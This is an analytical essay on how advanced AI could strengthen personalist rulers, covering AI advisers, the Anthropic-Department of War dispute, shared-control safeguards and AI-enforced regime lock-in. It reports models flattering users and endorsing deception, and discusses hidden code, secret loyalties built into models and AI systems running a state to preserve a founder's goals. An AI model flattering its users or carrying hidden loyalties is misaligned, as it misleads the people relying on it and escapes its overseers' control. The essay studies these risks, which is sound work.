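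Foreign states could tamper with a ruler's weapons through the supply chain. In September 2024, thousands of Hezbollah members' pagers exploded because Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in them before Hezbollah bought them. Hidden code in a drone would be harder to find than explosives in a pager. A foreign supplier could use it to disable a client's army or to help a rival it preferred. Personalist rulers who can't build their own weapons would be especially exposed.

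Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A dictator would want that limit to apply to everyone except himself. He might buy from several providers, since separate systems from China, Russia and his own engineers would be harder to take over all at once. But these systems would then coordinate badly, much like the rival forces in Iraq's army in 1980, and he would have more suppliers who could betray him.

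If he did solve these problems, war would become less risky for him personally. Machines would spare him some of the anger that follows casualties and conscription. In the earlier example, the personalist ruler needed a 44 percent chance of winning. If an automated army cut his chance of losing office after a defeat from 20 percent to 5 percent, he would need only a 17 percent chance. This calculation assumes that the enemy stops at the border, but an automated army that had just lost a war might not be able to stop an invasion.

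### Bad news and the invasion of Ukraine

All these calculations depend on the ruler knowing his chance of winning, and he may know it less well than other leaders do. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe describes a dilemma facing all dictators. The more people fear a dictator, the less they tell him what they think, so he can't judge how much support he has. The same fear affects officials' reports about the army, the economy and foreign enemies.

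A ruler can end up badly informed because he prefers mediocre officials, who are less likely to betray him. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, he chooses an adviser whose information is correct somewhere between 50 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss, and 100 percent. Suppose a policy has a 20 percent chance of endangering the regime. If an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time calls it safe, the chance of danger falls to about 3 percent. If the adviser is right only 60 percent of the time, it falls only to about 14 percent. Egorov and Sonin point out that a mediocre adviser can cause a disaster without being disloyal.

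They argue that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a mistake of this kind. Putin had increasingly relied on old personal connections and had given senior government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion he ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they fully supported it. *Putin's War and Personalist Authoritarianism*, a Niskanen Center interview, gives a similar explanation, that personalist rulers make unwise choices because they have purged the people who might have told them the truth.

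On 21 February, Russian television showed Putin asking his Security Council whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stumbled over his answer, and Putin kept telling him to speak plainly until he agreed. The invasion began three days later. According to Koning, Putin may have known that his army lacked the logistics for a long campaign but expected a quick victory. After two weeks, the army's only significant gain was the city of Kherson, and a 60-kilometre column of vehicles was waiting for fuel and repairs.

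Advisers' fear of Putin can't fully explain his misjudgments, because people with nothing to fear from him made some of the same mistakes. Feldstein recalls that he, like most others, expected Ukraine to hold out for two or three weeks at best. But many outsiders did foresee that a war would be extremely costly, which is why most analysts thought Putin was bluffing. An honest adviser in Moscow might have correctly warned him of those costs even while underestimating Ukraine's resistance.

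### Would an AI adviser be more candid?

In 2022 the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI would probably make a ruler more deluded. He might hope to get information from it that his officials withhold, since a model has no career to protect. But models learn from data that people produce, and in a dictatorship fear leads citizens to hide their views and officials to make their figures look better. The ruler bases policy on the model's conclusions, officials adjust their next reports to fit the policy, and the model learns from those reports. He may also trust the conclusions more than he would trust an official because they come from a machine.

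The risky policy example shows how much damage filtered reports can do. Suppose the AI makes no mistakes of its own, but the officials who supply its information hide a real danger 70 percent of the time.

| Source that calls the policy safe | Chance that it is dangerous anyway |
|---|---|
| Adviser who is right 90% of the time | 3% |
| Adviser who is right 60% of the time | 14% |
| Perfect AI that reads only officials' reports | 15% |
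| The same AI with other evidence that exposes half of the hidden dangers | 8% |

The perfect AI is slightly worse than the mediocre adviser if it takes officials' reports at face value. It could do better by allowing for what they leave out. If it knew how often officials had hidden problems in the past, it could tell the ruler that a reassuring report still left a 15 percent chance of danger, which most officials would not dare to say.

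Farrell, Newman and Wallace wrote before language models could search through large amounts of foreign material. A model can now compare an army's reports with satellite pictures, fuel purchases and what the enemy publishes. This helps most with things that can be counted. Putin might have learned from such a check in 2022 that he had problems with lorries and fuel, but he would have learned less about whether Ukrainians would fight.

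Even a well-informed model may flatter the person who uses it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it praised and agreed with users too much. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people rated the flattering answers as better and placed more trust in the models that gave them.

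Those users were ordinary people asking about their own lives, not rulers planning wars. Developers also know about the problem and can train models to flatter less. But a ruler who prefers agreeable advisers will probably prefer an agreeable model too, and nobody in his government can make him keep one that disagrees with him.

A ruler who wanted the truth could get more of it from AI than from his officials. He could use one model to make the case for an invasion and another to make the case against it, and keep a record of which forecasts came true. Saddam's changes late in the war with Iran suggest that some rulers will accept unwelcome methods once they fear defeat enough. But a ruler usually decides to start a war before that, when he is confident, and he will have few past wars against which to check a model's forecasts.

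## What if the leading AI states become more personalist?

Few long-established personalist rulers govern countries that can build frontier AI. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of it, and the leaders of both countries could still escape some of the checks on their power.

AI hardware is concentrated too. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83 percent of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and three other American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A president who could command these companies would have far more AI than any established personalist ruler is likely to obtain.

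In an earlier example with invented numbers, a personalist ruler had a 16 percent chance of both obtaining advanced AI and controlling it personally. In a country certain to have advanced AI, the risk is just as high if the leader has only a 16 percent chance of taking personal control. The harm could also spread further, because only the ruler of a leading AI state could plausibly use AI to dominate other countries.

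### Xi Jinping's consolidation of power

In November 2012 Xi became general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party and chairman of its Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. His predecessor, Hu Jintao, gave up both posts after two five-year terms as party leader. In March 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two. The limit had never applied to the party and military posts, which matter more, but abolishing it signalled that Xi might not step down as Hu had.

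In October 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader at 69, a year past the customary retirement age. Premier Li Keqiang, who was younger and not one of Xi's followers, left the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body. Observers considered all four new members allies of Xi.

Xi's early military purges removed generals who had risen under his predecessors, but later ones removed his own appointees. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a serving vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. On 21 September 2026 it expelled both Zhang Youxia, another vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the commission's Joint Staff Department (China Military, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026). The Straits Times (2026), in *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, describes Zhang as a close ally of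 Xi and lists disloyalty among the charges. The military's newspaper wrote that the expulsions had removed a political danger (The New Indian Express, *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece*, 2026).

The party expelled 33 people on 29 October. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports that this left only two of the commission's seven seats filled, one of them by Xi.

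### Does the party still constrain Xi?

The party arguably still constrains Xi. He governs through about 100 million party members, and local officials can delay or dilute his policies. He also gives way sometimes, as when the government dropped its pandemic restrictions in December 2022. The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior leaders, had to approve the expulsion of Zhang and Liu.

The Politburo's approval is weak evidence that Xi is constrained, because he had overseen the selection of its members and the reports they approved came from the military commission he chairs. His giving way to protests and a weak economy also doesn't show that his colleagues could overrule him. Xi removed a Politburo member with a senior military post, and nobody visibly resisted. Purges can be a sign of fear as well as strength, but removing someone that senior without visible resistance makes Xi look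 more like what Svolik calls an established autocrat than a contested one.

The party could still govern without Xi. He did not found it and, as far as outsiders can tell, has not built a private army, so at least two of the eight indicators of personalism do not apply to him. China is still a party state, but there is little sign that anyone in the party can stop him.

### Who controls China's frontier models?

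Private firms build most of China's leading models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is a listed company and Moonshot is a start-up. But these firms would find it hard to refuse the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to help the intelligence services, and since August 2023 the government has required security assessments of many AI services offered to the public. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them.

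Many Chinese firms also publish their models' weights, so the army or a security ministry can run the models without asking the developer. But a provincial party secretary or an ambitious general can do the same, so the weights alone give Xi no advantage over his rivals. To gain one, he would need control of the chips and data, or a version of a model that obeyed only him. There is no public evidence that he has ordered such a model. Party and state institutions supervise Chinese AI, but after so many purges, few of their heads would be likely to object if Xi demanded direct command.

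### Personalism in the United States

In 2021 Frantz and colleagues named the United States under Donald Trump as a democracy where observers saw power concentrating in the leader. Using their index, they found that personalism had risen in democracies in recent years, and that democracies with more personalist leaders were more likely to erode. They suggested treating a leader's creation of a new party as a warning sign, which is absent here because Trump took over a party founded in 1854. But he had never held public office before becoming president in 2017, which the index tends to count as a sign of personalism.

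Polarisation might explain part of the link between personalist parties and democratic erosion. Frantz and colleagues found that polarisation rises after leaders with personalist parties win power. Voters who fear the other party may tolerate an attack on the courts by their own, even if they support democracy as much as before. But this explanation is untested here, and many democracies in the data are younger and poorer than the United States.

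Most research on personal control of the security forces covers dictatorships. Frantz and colleagues note that such control varies less in democracies, so Chin and colleagues' estimates of how much personalised forces hinder democracy can't be applied directly to the United States. In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and air force. Presidents have the authority to replace their senior commanders, so these dismissals do not prove that Trump controls the army personally. But military lawyers advise commanders on which orders are lawful, and that question became central to a dispute over AI a year later.

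### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms always barred the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department accepted those terms for some time, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

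In a January 2026 memo (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. He also wrote in the memo that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as intended.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

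Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. The table sets out both sides' arguments, including some they made later in court.

| Issue | Department of War | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how the military uses AI | Elected leaders and their appointees; a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations | The department makes military decisions, but a company can decline to sell AI for two uses |
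| Surveillance of Americans | The law should be the only limit | The law has not caught up: agencies can buy people's location and browsing records without a warrant, and AI can combine them |
| Autonomous weapons | The department needs AI for every lawful purpose | Current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human |
| Risk of sabotage | Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has it |

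On 27 February Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He did not sign the formal designation until four days later.

Some agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. The Treasury, the State Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and others soon followed, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Agencies with no part in the dispute were acting on a social media post. But an instruction to drop a supplier is fairly ordinary, so their obedience doesn't show that officials would carry out a plainly illegal order.

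The ban was also less complete than Trump's post suggested. In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, which it was offering for cyber defence. Senior White House officials discussed it with Amodei on 17 April, and according to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Having a product the government wanted apparently gave the company some bargaining power.

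Any government might want to decide for itself how its armed forces use AI, so Hegseth's demand alone is not a sign of personalism. The retaliation against Anthropic is more relevant, because Hegseth could have ended the contract and found another supplier. Instead, he tried to cut Anthropic off from thousands of other customers, and the president threatened it with criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition.

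### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a hearing before acting. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary, Emil Michael, had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

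On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government under the other law, which Congress passed in 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found a supply-chain risk wherever anyone might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the department will need new versions. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

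Both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, are Trump appointees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That doesn't prove they ruled out of loyalty. The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk more broadly than the law Lin applied, and the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while the appeals court found that it was responding to the rejected contract term.

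On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

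The courts have therefore restrained the administration only partly and slowly. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. A leader might gain similar deference from the courts for other uses of AI by starting or prolonging a conflict.

### What else could stop an American president?

Congress wrote both of the laws that Hegseth used and could narrow them. It also controls the department's budget. But Tsebelis's absorption rule applies here too. Congress is not an obstacle when its majority wants what the president wants, and members who need the president's endorsement to keep their seats have a reason to want the same things.

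US state governments run elections and command their own National Guard units unless the president takes control of those units. In 2025 Trump tried to deploy Guard troops in the Chicago area against the wishes of the governor of Illinois, and in December the Supreme Court refused to let him do so while the case continued. The state could object because it had its own government and lawyers, whom the president could not dismiss. China's provinces lack this independence because the party leadership appoints their leaders.

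American voters elect the whole House of Representatives every two years, and the constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Trump has won twice, so he cannot lawfully be elected again, whereas Xi has no term limit. Elections restrain a president only if officials count the votes honestly and the security forces obey the winner. A president with personal command of the AI used by election offices and the security forces could therefore weaken this check without cancelling an election.

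Officials can also refuse, resign or leak, but losing them would matter less if AI could do their work. Companies could also act as a check, and the Anthropic dispute is the best evidence so far of how well that works.

### Would several suppliers help?

Buying AI from several companies helps protect a government against sabotage by any one of them, but it makes refusals less likely to stop a leader, who needs only one supplier to agree. Suppose four companies can each provide the AI he wants, and each has a 70 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is 24 percent. If he punishes one company and each of the other three then has only a 40 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse is about 6 percent.

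Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google still filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse. If enough of these employees refused to work on a system, their employers might have trouble delivering it, but they will have less leverage as AI does more of the engineering.

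The terms Anthropic fought to keep were also hard to enforce. They existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use. The company would have needed a whistleblower to reveal a breach and a court to punish it.

### AI that follows the law

A developer could instead train a model to refuse illegal orders, even from a president. Unlike a contract term, that refusal would still work on a secret network that the developer cannot see. But further training by the government's engineers might remove it, and some abuses are legal. In Amodei's surveillance example, agencies can lawfully buy the records of millions of people, so a model that refuses only illegal orders might agree to combine them.

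Someone also has to decide what the law means. In 2002, lawyers in the US Justice Department wrote opinions approving brutal interrogation methods, which the department later withdrew. A model that deferred to such opinions would obey whichever lawyers the leader had appointed. If the model relied on its own reading of the law, its developer would gain considerable influence over government by training it.

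The D.C. Circuit's ruling may make developers cautious about building such refusals. The majority treated changes made through training as a possible way to deny a product's function, even without a bad motive. A hostile secretary might therefore argue that a model trained to refuse certain orders is a supply-chain risk, although no court has decided that question.

Outsiders would also need to check that a model put the law first. The Department of War and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. These tests can detect flaws that the department cares about. They are less useful against a secretary who wants the model to obey him personally, because he commands some of the testers and can decide what to do about their findings. Inspectors who answered to Congress or the courts would be harder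 to control if they had access to secret systems and the leader could not dismiss them.

### Shared control and its enforcement

Governments could require several people to approve any change to a powerful AI system's instructions. Cryptography can partly enforce this rule, because a system can reject commands that lack enough digital signatures. If any three of five key holders can authorise a change, a leader who has appointed two loyal key holders needs only one more. The rule works better if different institutions choose the key holders and the leader cannot remove them.

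US nuclear weapons have a weaker form of shared control. Launch crews work in pairs so that one officer cannot fire a missile alone, but the president does not need anyone's agreement to order a launch. A similar arrangement for AI would guard against a rogue engineer but would not constrain the president.

Leaders can also undermine shared control without changing the rules. In November 2026, five of the seven seats on China's military commission were empty, which left few people to share power. In March 2025, Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, even though a law allowed their removal only for misconduct or similar reasons. Rules for sharing control of AI would need to cover vacancies and dismissals, for instance by freezing changes to a system until an independent body filled the empty seats. A leader might still threaten the key holders or order a second system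 without the locks, but that would take time and involve more people who might expose him.

### Protecting officials who refuse

Laws could protect officials and engineers who refuse illegal orders or report secret changes to an AI system. These protections matter most early on, while the leader still needs those people's help. But the leader may be able to dismiss them faster than a court can respond.

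In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate abuses inside government agencies, without giving Congress the notice the law required. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had been illegal but did not reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued. Protection would be stronger if a dismissed official automatically kept his post and his access to the system until a court had ruled, though this would still depend on someone in the agency letting him into the building.

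Each of these safeguards depends on someone the leader does not control, such as a judge, an inspector or a guard. Cryptographic locks and trained refusals can work for a while without an enforcer, which may give courts and legislators time to act. But if those institutions have already lost their independence, the locks and refusals may only delay the leader until his engineers remove them. China has fewer independent enforcers than the United States, so the same safeguards would probably restrain Xi much less than a US president.

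### Do these safeguards give companies too much power?

Voters did not elect Amodei or any other AI executive, and they can't vote them out. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Michael, the under secretary, gave the court a possible example of such a veto. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits.

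That arrangement would have given a private company a say in decisions during a war. Anthropic's supporters can answer that refusing to sell is different from governing. The company had offered to help the department move to another supplier, and it could not order anyone to do anything. This answer is convincing while the government has good alternatives, but it would be much less convincing if one company were far ahead of the rest, because its refusal could then determine what a government could do. Such a company might also be able to build secret loyalties into its models, as Forethought warns.

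Congress could resolve some of this conflict by setting the limits itself. It could require agencies to get a warrant before buying or combining Americans' personal records, and specify which decisions to use force must involve a human. The limits would come from elected legislators and apply to every supplier, so a president could not escape them by switching companies. The courts would still have to enforce them, including in wartime.

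## Could AI make personal rule outlast the ruler?

Even a leader whom no court, party or army can constrain will eventually die. Lock-in therefore requires someone or something to continue the rule afterwards. Dictators have long tried to arrange this without AI, with mixed results.

### When dictators die in office

Death is the most common way for long-serving personalist rulers to leave office. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied authoritarian leaders in power between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchs. Of the personalists who had ruled for at least 20 years, 40 percent died in office, protests removed 20 percent, and civil wars removed 13 percent.

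A ruler's death seldom ends the regime. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, an earlier article by the same two political scientists, covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012.

| Outcome | Ruler died in office | Ruler left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
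| Coup in the year the ruler left | 6% | 32% |

The comparison makes a ruler's death in office look less dangerous to the regime than it is. Coups and uprisings often remove the ruler and the regime together, so the other ways of leaving office were bound to look worse. The rulers who died in office had also served 16 years on average, compared with seven for the rest, so their regimes were probably stable already. Their allies had chosen not to overthrow them and had good reason to agree quickly on a successor who would protect their positions.

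Highly personalised dictatorships were more likely than others to collapse when the leader died, but most survived. Their collapse rate was 22 percent, compared with 6 percent for dictatorships with a strong party or another institution to manage the succession.

A regime can outlive its ruler without keeping his policies. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, his prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over smoothly, although the constitution gave the job to the chairman of the Senate. The ruling group stayed in power, but Mirziyoyev removed the long-serving head of the security service and released some political prisoners, and in 2019 his government moved Karimov's elder daughter from house arrest to prison. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after a long-serving ruler leaves, especially a personalist one. This is partly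 because repression usually rises towards the end of his rule. Only 20 percent of the long-serving personalist rulers were followed by democracy.

### Why naming an heir creates a rival

A ruler who wants his system to continue could name a successor and let him prepare. But the heir gains if the ruler dies early, and being the heir brings him the followers he needs to make that happen. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem. Without an heir, the ruler's supporters can't be sure that anyone will reward their loyalty after he dies, so they may seize power before then.

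Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan tried to solve this by handing the presidency to a chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 while remaining chairman of the Security Council. During the mass protests of January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested his allies. Other members of the elite may also object to the choice of heir. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017 when he seemed to be preparing his wife, Grace, to succeed him.

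Most dictators avoid the risk of naming a successor. *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession* (Lee 2026), an undergraduate thesis, finds that authoritarian regimes had a formal successor only about 21 percent of the time between 1966 and 2023, and a hereditary one about 3 percent of the time. In Lee's model, naming an heir usually makes the ruler less safe, because the people he passed over may attempt a coup before the heir grows too strong.

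Frantz and Stein's *Countering Coups* reaches the opposite conclusion, that succession rules protect dictators from coups. An ambitious official who expects to be promoted has more to gain by waiting than by plotting, which makes it harder for plotters to find partners. The disagreement may partly come from which rulers adopt such rules. Rulers who already feel safe can risk naming a successor, so they might have faced fewer coups even without the rules.

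### Successions that worked

European monarchs reduced the danger by choosing heirs young enough to wait. Suppose a king has 15 years left to live and a coup against him would have a 40 percent chance of success. His brother, who has 20 years left, would reign for five years if he waited. A coup would give him a 40 percent chance of 20 years, or eight on average, so he does better by rebelling. The king's son has 45 years left. He can expect 30 years on the throne if he waits and only 18 if he rebels.

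In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested this idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted monarchs as deposed if domestic enemies forced them out or murdered them, or if they died in a civil war.

| Who inherited | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
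| Candidate chosen by the elite | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Ruler's brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Inheritance by the eldest son spread over centuries in which monarchs were also becoming safer for other reasons, so the raw figures overstate its effect. Kokkonen and Sundell allowed for such trends in their statistical models and still found a lower risk.

Some modern dictators have also passed power to their sons. Brownlee's *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007) examines 258 non-monarchical rulers since the Second World War and finds 22 cases in which a son might have succeeded. In seven of these, the ruler had come to power before his party existed. Five of the seven groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other 15 cases, the party was older than the ruler, and only three rulers installed a son. A party that has already chosen a leader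 can choose another, whereas officials who have never done so may accept the son to avoid a fight among themselves. Personalist rulers with a suitable child are therefore better placed than party leaders to found a dynasty.

An heir also needs power of his own before the ruler dies. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) found that African autocracies whose constitutions named the vice president as successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions. A vice president controls money and jobs, which discourages rivals from challenging him. Naming a successor without such resources did not make a peaceful transition more likely.

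Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* contrasts Tanzania, where presidents seldom replaced their vice presidents, with Guinea, where Sékou Touré faced very few constraints. Touré died in March 1984, and the army seized power about a week later. The resources that would have helped a successor keep power would also have made him dangerous to Touré.

### North Korea's ruling family

Personal rule in North Korea has passed from father to son twice. Kim Il Sung led the state from its founding in 1948 and presented his son Kim Jong Il as heir in 1980, 14 years before his own death. Kim Jong Il suffered a stroke in 2008 and did not reveal his son Kim Jong Un's name to the public until 2010, the year before he died.

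*Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond* (Goldring and Ward, 2025) explains how the family managed this. The old ruler helps build a group of supporters for his heir from outside his own inner circle. The heir governs through this group while pushing aside his father's associates, and later turns on some of the group as well. Kim Jong Un dismissed the army's chief of staff within seven months of taking power and had his uncle Jang Song Thaek executed in December 2013.

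A third succession may already be under way. Kim is 42, and since late 2022 he has taken his daughter, reportedly named Ju Ae and now about 13, to missile launches and military parades. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter* (2026), South Korea's intelligence service judged in April that she appeared to be next in line. In December the service was still checking whether she had an older brother, but thought any such brother could not succeed Kim.

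ABC News' *S. Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong Un has a son* (2026) reports that some experts doubt elderly officials would obey a woman, while others think Kim is too young to name an heir without weakening himself. His daughter is 29 years younger than he is, so if he chose her, she could at least wait to succeed him.

The Kims have ruled North Korea for 78 years without advanced AI, including through a famine in the 1990s. No other modern personal dictatorship has come as close to lock-in. Other personalist rulers could not easily copy them, because the Kims had a large party bureaucracy, a closed border and Chinese support.

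### Arguments that a regime could become permanent

*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, considers how a totalitarian state, one that tries to control nearly every part of life, might last a thousand years. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed because later leaders did not share their predecessors' commitment, which comparisons with richer, freer countries had helped undermine. Caplan therefore thought the greatest dangers were technologies that would solve the succession problem, such as longer lives for rulers or tests to identify disloyal people, and a world government that would leave no freer country for comparison.

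He guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 percent if it fell to one. These numbers are one person's judgement, but they show how much his argument depends on foreign rivals disappearing.

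*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve a founder's goals after his death. AGI here means AI that can do any relevant task at least as well as people. The founder would record his goals in digital form, and AI systems would run the state according to that record. Other copies of these systems would check them for errors and replace any that had changed. The systems would also use their control of the economy and the army to stop anyone from interfering.

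Digital records can last a very long time because errors in one copy can be corrected from the others. Suppose an archive holds five copies of the founder's goals, each with a 1 percent chance of corruption every year, and restores damaged copies from the majority. It loses the original only if at least three copies fail in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of that is about one in 100,000 each year. An enemy who altered all five copies together would defeat this protection.

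Even when the words are preserved, people can disagree about what they mean, as they have with constitutions for centuries. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AI could also solve this problem. It compares an AI-enforced constitution to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant. A dictator could leave a model trained on everything he had said and written, and give it the final word on every new law.

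### Which assumptions do current systems meet?

Caplan's argument doesn't require AGI, while Finnveden and colleagues' does. The table compares what each needs with the systems of late 2026.

| Assumption | Argument that needs it | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The state can identify disloyal people reliably | Caplan | Partly: AI can search records and messages but often misses careful plotters |
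| Digital goals survive exactly | Finnveden and colleagues | Yes, if someone maintains the copies |
| AI can run the state and its security forces | Finnveden and colleagues | Partly: agents can do long office and software tasks but much less physical work |
| AI keeps to its goals through every upgrade | Finnveden and colleagues | No: developers can't reliably verify a model's goals |
| No outside power can overthrow the regime | Both, for the longest periods | No |

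The missing parts could arrive soon. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, will start within ten years. It predicts that many new ways of making power last would follow in quick succession. But AI research alone could not provide the last condition. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could survive for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. A ruler of one country would have to defeat those powers or persuade them to join him.

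### How much longer might a regime last?

The effect of removing some dangers but not others is easier to see with a calculation. The hazard rate is the chance that a regime falls in a given year, given survival until then. If it stays at *h*, half of such regimes will have fallen after *T* years:

T = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h)

The rates below are illustrative. The starting rate, a 6 percent chance each year that the regime ends, lies between the rates implied by the median lifespans of personalist regimes and of all dictatorships. Suppose that coups and revolts account for four of the six percentage points and that AI prevents both. The remaining two points come from the ruler's death and succession.

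| Illustrative case | Yearly hazard | Half have fallen after | Survive 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 6% | 11 years | 0.2% |
| AI removes coups and revolts | 2% | 34 years | 13% |
| AI also halves the danger from succession | 1% | 69 years | 37% |
| AI removes coups and revolts but adds a 1-point risk of its own | 3% | 23 years | 5% |

Removing coups and revolts triples the typical regime's life, but most regimes without them still fall within a century. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a risk of falling of about 0.07 percent a year.

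The record of deaths in office suggests that the estimate of two percentage points a year for succession is somewhat high. If a ruler dies in office every 20 years and 22 percent of personalist regimes collapse when that happens, succession adds about 1.2 points to the annual risk of collapse. At the 6 percent collapse rate of more institutionalised regimes, it would add only 0.3 points. AI that made personal successions as safe as those managed by a party would therefore remove much of the remaining risk.

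The calculation also treats the dangers as separate, but they are connected. Rivals often settle a succession by a coup, and an AI-run army that prevented coups would settle it in favour of whoever the army obeyed once the ruler died.

### Longer lives and instructions that bind successors

Rulers have noticed that medicine might postpone their deaths. In September 2025, an open microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, including medical advances that greatly extend healthy life. No treatment available today comes close to doing this.

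Longer lives would also give heirs more reason to attempt a coup. In the earlier example, the son did better by waiting. Suppose a treatment adds 40 years to both his life and his father's. If he waits 55 years for the throne, he can now expect to rule for 30, but a coup with a 40 percent chance of giving him all 85 years would give him 34 on average. A ruler who expected to live that long would be wise not to name an heir.

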